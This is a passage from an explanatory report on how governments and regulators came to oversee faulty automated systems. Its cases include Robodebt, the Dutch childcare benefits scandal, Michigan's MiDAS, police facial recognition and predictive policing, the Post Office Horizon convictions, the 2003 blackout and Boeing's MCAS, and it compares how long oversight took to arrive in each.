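Some related changes have gone further:

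- A law of 2024 replaced the appeals tribunal and brought back the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on government decision-making that had stopped work in 2015. The Commission had recommended its return.
- From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use. The duty is binding, but it doesn't require an agency to tell a claimant that a program decided her case.
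- A government policy of December 2025 imposes assessments and internal registers on agencies that use AI. It is not a law, and as Chaney points out, it would not have covered Robodebt, since dividing by 26 isn't AI.
- The government also put forward a bill that would oblige agencies to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, as the Parliament of Australia explains. This addresses the problem of 2017 directly, though it concerns investigations of every kind.

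Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wrote in April 2026 that "nothing has changed" (*Safeguards Are Urgently Needed to Prevent a Robodebt Repeat*, 2026). Given the items above, that goes too far as a description of the past decade, but she was right about the general framework. On 7 September she introduced a bill that would require a risk assessment before an agency automates significant decisions, let officials override high-risk ones, create a public register, and have the Ombudsman audit the systems (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). By late November the bill had not moved past its introduction.

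The government has a reasonable case for taking some care. A framework must fit many existing laws and cover everything from a visa checklist to a machine-learning model. Chaney herself accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent. But agencies have continued to automate more without waiting for the framework. The Ombudsman issued a guide to automated decisions in 2007, nine years before automated Robodebt notices began, and the 2025 edition is still voluntary.

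In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026), the former tribunal member, tried to work out how a similar scheme would fare today by imagining a flawed new system, beginning with how citizens would discover that a program was involved. Many people probably wouldn't find out. The Information Commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

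Two later cases test this more directly. The first is the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which job seekers can lose benefits for missing appointments or other obligations. Parliament changed the law in 2022 to require an official to weigh each cancellation, but nobody updated the computer system to match. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found the resulting cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*. By then the government had suspended the most severe penalties. In October 2026, Brookes reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of these penalties were about to resume.

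The second example is a tool that sets funding for older people who need care at home. From November 2025, human assessors entered their observations and an algorithm chose the level of support, which the assessors could not change. The health department received 834 requests for internal review in the tool's first months. In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had run the system unreasonably and had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The department pointed to 22,000 live trials, but the Ombudsman replied that these had used earlier versions of the tool. The investigation did not test how often the algorithm was wrong. People should be able to seek review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

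The Ombudsman seems to have become bolder. It began the 2025 investigation on its own initiative and addressed legality directly, which its 2017 report had not done. With Robodebt in mind, it achieved a good deal in the job seekers' case using its existing powers. But the aged-care tool still became compulsory before anyone could override it, the sort of mistake a framework might have prevented.

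### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and settles the difference later. In 2013 Dutch television exposed gangs who had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Members of parliament demanded tougher checks. This visible failure led to quick action, but the action targeted claimants and gave more power to an agency that few outsiders were watching.

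From that year the tax office used a risk model to choose which applications to check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) explains how the model worked. Staff trained it on past applications that they had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score for the risk of error or fraud, and an official examined those with the highest scores without being told why they were high. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it could receive a higher score for that reason.

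The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, concluded in July 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality in its model was unlawful and discriminatory. Eligibility depended on lawful residence, which the office could have checked without giving the model anyone's nationality. The authority also found that the office had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens long after it should have deleted them. Staff had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud, the authority found.

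The risk model only selected people, and it probably did less harm than the rules and the investigators, though writers often call the affair an algorithm scandal. Much of the damage came from officials reading the law as all or nothing. If a family received €12,000 in a year and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill itself, but could document only €900, the tax office could demand the entire €12,000 back. It also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of normal repayment plans. Other families were harmed without the model, when a special team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all their customers.

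Parents' lawyers complained from 2014 onward. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards the customers of one childcare agency and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside, and the public first heard of it in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families, which called their treatment disproportionate and recommended compensation. The tax office did not pay, and the Ombudsman could not order it to.

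The courts could have given the tax office orders, but for years they mostly sided with it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the law required parents to repay in full, and lower courts generally followed. It did not rule until October 2019 that the tax office could consider whether a repayment was proportionate. The court could have read the law that way earlier, and it later apologised to the parents.

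Parliament was also badly placed to check the decisions because it had passed the strict law and called for the crackdown. When two members, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, began asking persistent questions, ministers gave incomplete answers, and parents who requested their own files received largely blacked-out pages. The two members needed help from journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw, whose reporting from 2018 turned scattered complaints into a national story.

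A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. By then the usual estimate was that the tax office had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud. The number of parents recognised as victims has since far exceeded that estimate. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. Rutte won the election and led the next cabinet.

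### Fines, a register and a coordination unit

The Data Protection Authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 over its use of nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines were large by Dutch standards, but a ministry pays fines with public money that goes back to the treasury, so their main effect was to embarrass the ministry.

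In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which agencies describe what their algorithms are for and what data they use. By 2025 agencies had entered hundreds of algorithms, though the law still did not require them to. A voluntary register helps journalists learn what systems a city or ministry runs, but it is much less useful for finding those an agency would rather not disclose.

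A unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms started work inside the Data Protection Authority in January 2023, with a first-year budget of €1 million and plans to more than triple it by 2026. The press often calls it the algorithm watchdog. It collects signals of risk, publishes regular reports on them, and helps regulators in different fields agree on how to apply the rules. The government gave it no power to approve systems before use, order them switched off, or issue fines. The authority itself can investigate and fine under privacy law, but it already had those powers when the tax office was misusing nationality data.

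The five dates are harder to fill in for these cases than for share trading:

| Entry | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2015 (pilot), 2016 (automated notices) | 2013 (risk model) |
| First documented warning | Late 2014, from government lawyers | From 2014, in complaints by parents' lawyers |
| Visible failure | December 2016 | From 2018, in the press |
| First binding independent oversight | General powers of tribunals and courts from the start; none for automated decisions as such | General powers of courts and the privacy regulator from the start; first ruling on the model in July 2020 |
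| Present state | Framework still in preparation in 2026 | Coordination unit without powers of its own; register voluntary in 2025 |

The oversight lag was zero in both countries if the general powers of courts and tribunals count, but Australia still has no oversight designed for automated decisions, more than eleven years after the pilot. That gap better explains what went wrong. An appeal tribunal sees one claimant at a time and can correct that claimant's debt, while a faulty formula repeats the same error in hundreds of thousands of cases. Only the agency saw all of those cases together.

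### MiDAS, and who pays for a wrong decision

Michigan made a similar error on a smaller scale. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' records and could issue fraud findings without any human check. One of its methods was to spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. Claimants received a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and the system could count a missing reply as an admission. The state charged penalties of up to four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued. It reviewed 22,427 of these findings and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review, finished in 2017,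 put the error rate at about 85% for more than 40,000 fully automated findings and at 44% for those that involved staff. The 44% rate suggests that adding a person to a bad process isn't enough to fix it.

The people who received these demands were mostly poor or recently out of work, and they didn't know one another. The brokers who lost money when Nasdaq's computers failed in 2012 had lawyers, trade associations and direct access to the regulator. A Robodebt bill could be a few thousand dollars, ruinous for the person who received it but too small to justify the cost of a Federal Court case. Many people paid because they assumed the government's figures were right. The cases stayed separate until legal aid lawyers, a persistent advocate or a newspaper connected them.

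Each agency also shifted the burden of proof to claimants. Australians had to produce old payslips, Dutch parents had to document every euro of their own contribution, and workers in Michigan had to answer a questionnaire that they might never have seen. This made the systems cheap to run, but it also hid their errors. When claimants have to disprove a debt, the agency may not discover that it lacks evidence for it. Debts that claimants can't disprove count as successful recoveries, so a high error rate can look like a high rate of fraud.

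Governments had often counted on the recovered money in advance. Australia's 2015 budget expected savings of $1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt, so an official who wanted to stop the averaging also had to explain how to fill the gap in the budget. The Dutch tax office justified hiring extra fraud staff by the money they would bring in. In Michigan, penalties went into a fund for running the unemployment agency, and its balance grew from a few million dollars to more than $150 million. Nobody had budgeted for the cost of errors. In Australia, Santow and Sacher (2026) put the eventual cost of redress at about $2 billion, more than the whole package was supposed to save.

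## What brought scrutiny to police algorithms and computer evidence?

Criminal defendants can challenge a program only if they know that somebody used it and can obtain its records. Without both, courts may not catch faulty software any sooner than a benefits agency's appeal system did, even though a defendant gets a judge and usually a lawyer. People whom American police arrested after a facial recognition search often didn't know about the search. The British sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted knew about the software, but the records that could have cleared them belonged to the Post Office and its supplier.

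### From a list of faces to an arrest

When detectives have a picture of an unknown suspect, a facial recognition program compares it with the photographs in a database and returns the most similar ones. The top match may closely resemble the suspect but be someone else, and all the matches will be wrong if the suspect isn't in the database.

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The following March the Michigan State Police searched for matches to a still from the shop's security video. An old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, came ninth on a list of candidates. An examiner judged it the best match and sent it to the Detroit police in a report, with a warning in capitals that this was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

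A detective then put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had not seen the theft but had watched the video. She picked Williams. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the ACLU, which represented Williams, the detective used the match and the lineup to obtain a warrant and left out facts that would have made the judge doubt it. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The public learned of the case that June from the New York Times.

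The lineup added almost no evidence for the match it seemed to confirm, because the software had selected Williams for looking like the man in the video. Anyone who compared the video with his photo was likely to see a resemblance. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States followed lineups of this kind.

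Detroit had used facial recognition since at least February 2017. The ACLU says the city had no policy on it when police ran the Williams search. In September 2019 the civilian Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department, approved a policy after residents objected to the technology's possible use on the city's street cameras. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, so it would have ruled out a search for a shoplifter. But police had run the Williams search six months earlier, and the warrant remained in force.

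Detroit had a form of advance oversight, because the board acted nine months before the public learned of a wrongful arrest. But the policy did not stop officers from combining a match with a lineup. In February 2023 they did so again and arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

### What the Detroit settlement added

Williams sued in 2021, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The new rules are in US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

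- Officers may not seek a warrant on a match plus a lineup. They need further independent evidence, and they need some before they hold the lineup at all.
- Only actual eyewitnesses may view a lineup, and the officer who runs it must not know which photo is the suspect's.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Their report must describe anything in the image that makes the match less reliable, such as poor light, and must accompany any request for a warrant.
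- The department must audit every arrest and warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The rules address the lineup problem directly, and the department had already changed some of its policies after the Woodruff arrest, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The arrangements for checking compliance are weaker. The department's own civil rights division carries out the audit, and the federal court can enforce the agreement only if one of the parties complains, which makes this fire-alarm oversight. The court's power to enforce it also ends after four years, in June 2028. Detroit's use of the tool has fallen, from 136 searches in 2021 to 100 in 2023 and fewer in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for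 Detroit police*.

### How many wrongful arrests?

Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, list 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested because of a false face recognition match, three of them in Detroit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. In a further case, police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and he later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest and let his lawsuit go ahead (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). If his account holds up, the known total is at least 15.

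The true number is probably higher, because police departments often didn't tell defendants about the searches, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI. In one case on the ACLU's list, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on a mailing list for investigators had run the search, and the police did not mention it to the court when they applied for her arrest warrant.

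Police point out that a person makes every arrest. Detroit's police chief blamed the Woodruff case on poor detective work. His predecessor said in 2020 that facial recognition software would name the wrong person about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. New York's police deny ever making a false arrest based on a match, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*, though the ACLU lists one from 2025.

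This defence has some merit. Witnesses picked out innocent people long before computers did, and nobody has published a count of how many searches led to a correct arrest, so 15 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Nor do they prove that a match is worse than an anonymous tip. But if officers are at fault, that is a reason for rules on what they may do with a match, and Detroit ended up with such rules.

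### Predictive policing in Los Angeles and Chicago

Police in Los Angeles began to use two forecasting programs in 2011. PredPol, the commercial one, used the type, place and time of recent crimes to mark squares 500 feet across where it forecast the next ones. It relied on a pattern in which burglaries and car thefts often cluster, like aftershocks following an earthquake. Officers were supposed to spend spare time in the squares.

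The other programme, Operation LASER, scored people as well as places. It gave people five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun and violent crime on their record. Each recent stop or interview by police added one point. Patrols received bulletins about the people with the highest scores. A man on probation whom police had listed as a gang member started with ten points. If officers saw his name in a bulletin, stopped him three times and found nothing, his score rose to thirteen.

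Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to predict who would shoot someone or get shot. A 2013 pilot ranked 426 people, largely by whether they had been arrested alongside people who were later murdered. Later versions scored almost 400,000 people on a scale that went up to 500, using factors such as their age at their latest arrest and how often they had been shot. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the pilot in 2016 and found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers seem to have used the list to find suspects, although it was meant partly for offering people help.

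Scrutiny came late in both cities, and no single disaster prompted it. In Los Angeles, campaigners obtained documents through a public records lawsuit, and in 2018 the civilian police commission asked its inspector general to investigate. The report came out in March 2019, about eight years after deployment. It found that 44% of the people in the "chronic offender" programme had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and that police divisions had chosen people in different ways. The inspector general could not tell whether PredPol had reduced crime, partly because the data on how long officers spent in the squares were unreliable.

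Chicago's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the police department's risk scores were unreliable, that officers had too little training in using them, and that the department had poor control over who could see them. The models also counted arrests that had never led to a conviction.

By then Chicago had already stopped using the scores, in November 2019, as the federal grant for them ran out. Los Angeles ended LASER in April 2019 and PredPol a year later, when the police chief cited the pandemic's effect on the budget. Neither inspector general could have ordered the programmes to end, since both could only investigate and recommend. But the departments had little reason to pay for better data, validation and training when they could not show that the programmes worked. Unlike a stock exchange, which can't close to have its computers inspected, a police force can drop a forecast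 and send out patrols as before. The drawback is that neither city had to write lasting rules for any tool it bought next.

Some evidence favoured the programmes. In a randomised trial that PredPol's founders and colleagues published in 2015, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did, and patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. A follow-up study of Los Angeles found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed analysts. The researchers had an interest in the result, and comparing the algorithm with analysts can't reveal a bias that both share. But there is better evidence for PredPol, which forecast where crime would happen, than for either city's scoring of people.

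### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and their contracts made them cover shortfalls. If Horizon showed money missing, they had to pay it or explain it. In one branch in 2015, the system recorded a single £8,000 cash transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

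The Post Office treated many such shortfalls as theft or false accounting. In England and Wales it brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data, including those in cases brought by other prosecutors.

A change in the law made these cases harder to defend. Section 69 of a 1984 act required anyone using a computer's output as evidence to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this section, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). From 2000, as Horizon was spreading, courts instead presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.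 If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the system was reliable.

The evidence that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was faulty was in Fujitsu's error logs. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, asked for more of the system's data before her trial and got very little of it. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

### Ten years of evidence, four nights of television

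Fujitsu, which built Horizon, and the Post Office, which bought it, argued over errors in its accounts during acceptance tests in 1999, before most branches had the system. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon for their losses. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported defects in 2013. The Post Office mostly stopped prosecuting after that, but it continued to defend the system and the old convictions.

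Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and 554 others sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in its Horizon accounting system had caused false shortfalls, and that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts from outside the branches, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs.

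Proof was available to anyone from that day, yet four years later the courts had quashed only about a tenth of the convictions, one appeal at a time. From 1 to 4 January 2024, ITV broadcast the four-part drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. On 10 January the prime minister promised a law to clear the sub-postmasters as a group, and on 24 May the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own act.

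Ministers already knew most of what the drama showed, but now millions of viewers were angry, in what was likely to be an election year. A solution was also ready, because the government's own advisory board on Horizon compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions a few weeks before. The drama was not the only cause, since a public inquiry had been hearing evidence since 2022. But public attention explains the timing much better than new facts about the software do.

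Payments have taken longer. The government had paid more than £1 billion to thousands of people by the summer of 2025, and those whose convictions the 2024 act had quashed could take a fixed £600,000 instead of having their losses assessed. Two groups were still waiting in 2026. The welfare department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that critics accused the department of delaying a review of those cases. The second group had been convicted on data from Capture, the program some branches used before Horizon. The government has agreed to compensate them, but the Post Office was opposing the first of their appeals in March, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

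### The presumption today

The 2024 act did not change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in early 2025 and proposed that any reform should cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026, then withdrew the amendment in the hope that the government would offer an alternative. By the next debate in March, peers expected the minister to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, welcomed the minister's engagement but complained that this would leave the presumption in place.

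The government's caution has some basis. Almost every prosecution now uses some computer evidence, and officials fear long delays if prosecutors must prove that each device worked. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that officials also blame the Horizon convictions on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose evidence. Section 69 might not have prevented Misra's conviction, because the Post Office had a Fujitsu engineer willing to testify that the system was sound. A right to see the error logs would have helped her more. But a presumption in the Post Office's favour gave it less reason to look for the faults, and little has changed for defendants facing evidence from a company's software.

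By the five dates, the three cases look like this:

| Entry | Facial recognition, Detroit | Predictive policing, Los Angeles and Chicago | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | By February 2017 | 2011 and 2013 | 1999 |
| First documented warning | October 2016, in a Georgetown University study of US police | By 2016, from researchers and civil rights groups | 1999, in acceptance tests |
| Visible failure | June 2020 | No single event | December 2019 in court; January 2024 for most of the public |
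| First binding independent oversight | September 2019 (civilian board's policy) | None; inspectors general could only recommend | General powers of courts from the start; first ruling on the software in 2019 |
| Present state | Court can enforce the settlement until June 2028 | Programmes ended in 2019 and 2020 | Convictions quashed; presumption still in place in March 2026 |

### Bridges and the British rules on live facial recognition

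British police also use live facial recognition. Cameras scan everyone who passes, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The Court of Appeal described the method in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). Each comparison produces a similarity score, and if the score is above a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who looks at both pictures before anyone is stopped. The police can set the threshold where they like, and lowering it catches more wanted people but produces more false alarms.

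South Wales Police used this system about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was probably scanned twice. The software never flagged him and no officer stopped him. He sued over his right to private life and lost in 2019.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds. Police had no clear guidance on where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, which left "too broad a discretion" to individual officers. The force's data protection assessment was deficient. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges noted no clear evidence that it was. They rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges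 was small.

Litigation provided the oversight here, before any wrongful arrest was publicised. Existing regulators had not stopped the police from running the trial. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner could do little more than advise police and encourage them to follow a code. A court can order change, but only if a claimant with time and legal backing brings a case, and it decides only the points the claimant raises.

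A second case shows this limit. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police in London stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after live facial recognition software confused him with his brother. Officers threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy. The High Court of Justice rejected their challenge in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy, rewritten in September 2024, allows live facial recognition only at crime hotspots, for protective security, where missing people are likely to be, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a written assessment of each use. The judges found these limits clear enough to satisfy human rights law.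 They did not decide whether the technology works or whether its use is proportionate, and the claimants had not argued that the force broke its equality duty.

In late 2026, general privacy, equality and human rights law and each force's own policy govern police facial recognition, but no act of Parliament deals with it specifically. On 4 November the government promised one. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes a statutory code, independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to ban a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

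The Home Office also presents evidence in favour of the cameras. Its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) reports that London's police recorded 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 more between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are a real benefit, and police might have taken much longer to find some of these people without the cameras. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Home Office gives no figure for similar areas without the cameras.

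William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but says it lacks detail on the watchdog's powers and budget. He adds in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that forces still differ in how they use the cameras. As of 17 November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament, though it had already paid to triple the number of camera vans.

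## What did it take to oversee automation in power grids, aircraft and cars?

Robodebt's victims and the British sub-postmasters spent years trying to show that a computer was at fault. But millions of people hear of a blackout or a plane crash the same day, and official investigators then reconstruct what the software did, often to the second. Even so, new binding rules took two to four years in the three cases below, and in one of them an experienced regulator had approved the faulty system before it entered service.

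### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the US cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. The trouble began in the Ohio control room of a utility called FirstEnergy.

Grid operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on a program that sounds an alarm when a reading passes a set limit or a switch changes position. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., FirstEnergy's alarm program got stuck while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. The operators' screens still showed mostly valid readings, but the alarms had stopped, and FirstEnergy had no separate alarm for a failure of the program itself. Engineers at General Electric, which supplied the software, later traced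 the fault to a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes try to change the same data at almost the same time.

At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working. A neighbouring utility had already phoned about a line that had briefly shut down, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or record of the shutdown.

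A heavily loaded power line heats up and sags. Over about 40 minutes from 3:05, three of FirstEnergy's main lines sagged into trees the company had failed to trim and shut down. Each shutdown pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Just before 4:06 another major line shut down under the load. Relays (automatic switches that protect equipment) then disconnected lines and power stations across the region much faster than anyone could have intervened, and by 4:13 most of the Northeast had lost power.

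The software fault did not bring down any of these lines. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability body, attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. That is partly fair, because the program had failed before and FirstEnergy had neither a backup nor a procedure for checking it. But the Task Force calculated that at 3:05 the grid could still have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 components. Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to act.

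### How voluntary grid standards became binding

The electricity industry founded NERC, then the North American Electric Reliability Council, in 1968 in response to a 1965 blackout that affected 30 million people. NERC wrote operating standards and audited utilities, but it couldn't penalise anyone or make a utility fix the problems an audit found. The companies it oversaw funded it indirectly. NERC's investigators found that FirstEnergy and the regional bodies that were supposed to oversee it committed seven violations of NERC policies on the day of the 2003 blackout, none of which carried a fine.

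Much the same thing had happened in the western United States seven years earlier, in August 1996. Power lines sagged into untrimmed trees, operators did not realise for an hour that the grid was in danger, and 7.5 million people lost power. Investigators recommended better tree-trimming, displays and training. According to the Task Force, NERC had no effective way to track whether anyone carried out such recommendations.

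Advisers had also identified the legal gap. A panel appointed by NERC called for binding standards in December 1997, and a Department of Energy task force did so in 1998. The Senate passed a bill in 2000, but the House did not. Much of the industry supported the proposal, so the delay came more from Congress tying it to larger disputes about energy than from utilities blocking regulation.

After the August 2003 blackout, the grid reliability rules were still part of a broad energy bill. A Senate filibuster stopped that bill in November 2003, largely because it would also have protected makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits. The Task Force that investigated the blackout called enacting the reliability rules the most important step the United States could take. Congress passed them in the Energy Policy Act, which the president signed on 8 August 2005, almost two years after the blackout.

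The Act required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales between states, to certify an organisation that would write and enforce reliability standards. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, and utilities that violate one face penalties of up to $1 million a day. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. Industry engineers still help draft the standards, which keeps expertise in the process. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the previous year.

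Binding standards have not ended large blackouts. One in September 2011 cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico, and investigators again found that operators had not known how fragile the grid was. FirstEnergy's operators had not been warned when their alarm program failed, and a standard requiring such a warning took effect only in April 2018.

### How a regulator approved MCAS

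Aviation already had a mandatory check that the grid lacked, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner model before it carries passengers. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that the FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

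Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which is flight-control software. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the function to low speeds and raised the largest single movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The extended version relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS would start again five seconds after they released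 it, and the Lion Air crew had to counter it more than 20 times.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in writing whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing didn't change the design, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

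The FAA missed this partly because it had delegated much of the work. It has long authorised manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf that designs meet the rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to them. These employees represented the regulator but depended on Boeing for pay and promotion, and 39% of respondents to an internal survey that year reported undue pressure. FAA specialists never had complete information about the more powerful version of MCAS.

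Congress had encouraged delegation. A law signed on 5 October 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash, made it harder for the FAA to take work back from manufacturers. Delegation also has a justification, because the FAA would otherwise need thousands more engineers, and the people who design a system usually understand it best. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the arrangement was sound and that removing it could make flying less safe.

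In its final report in September 2020, the Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX accidents on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Republican members called the report partisan (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*).

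### The risk estimate between the two crashes

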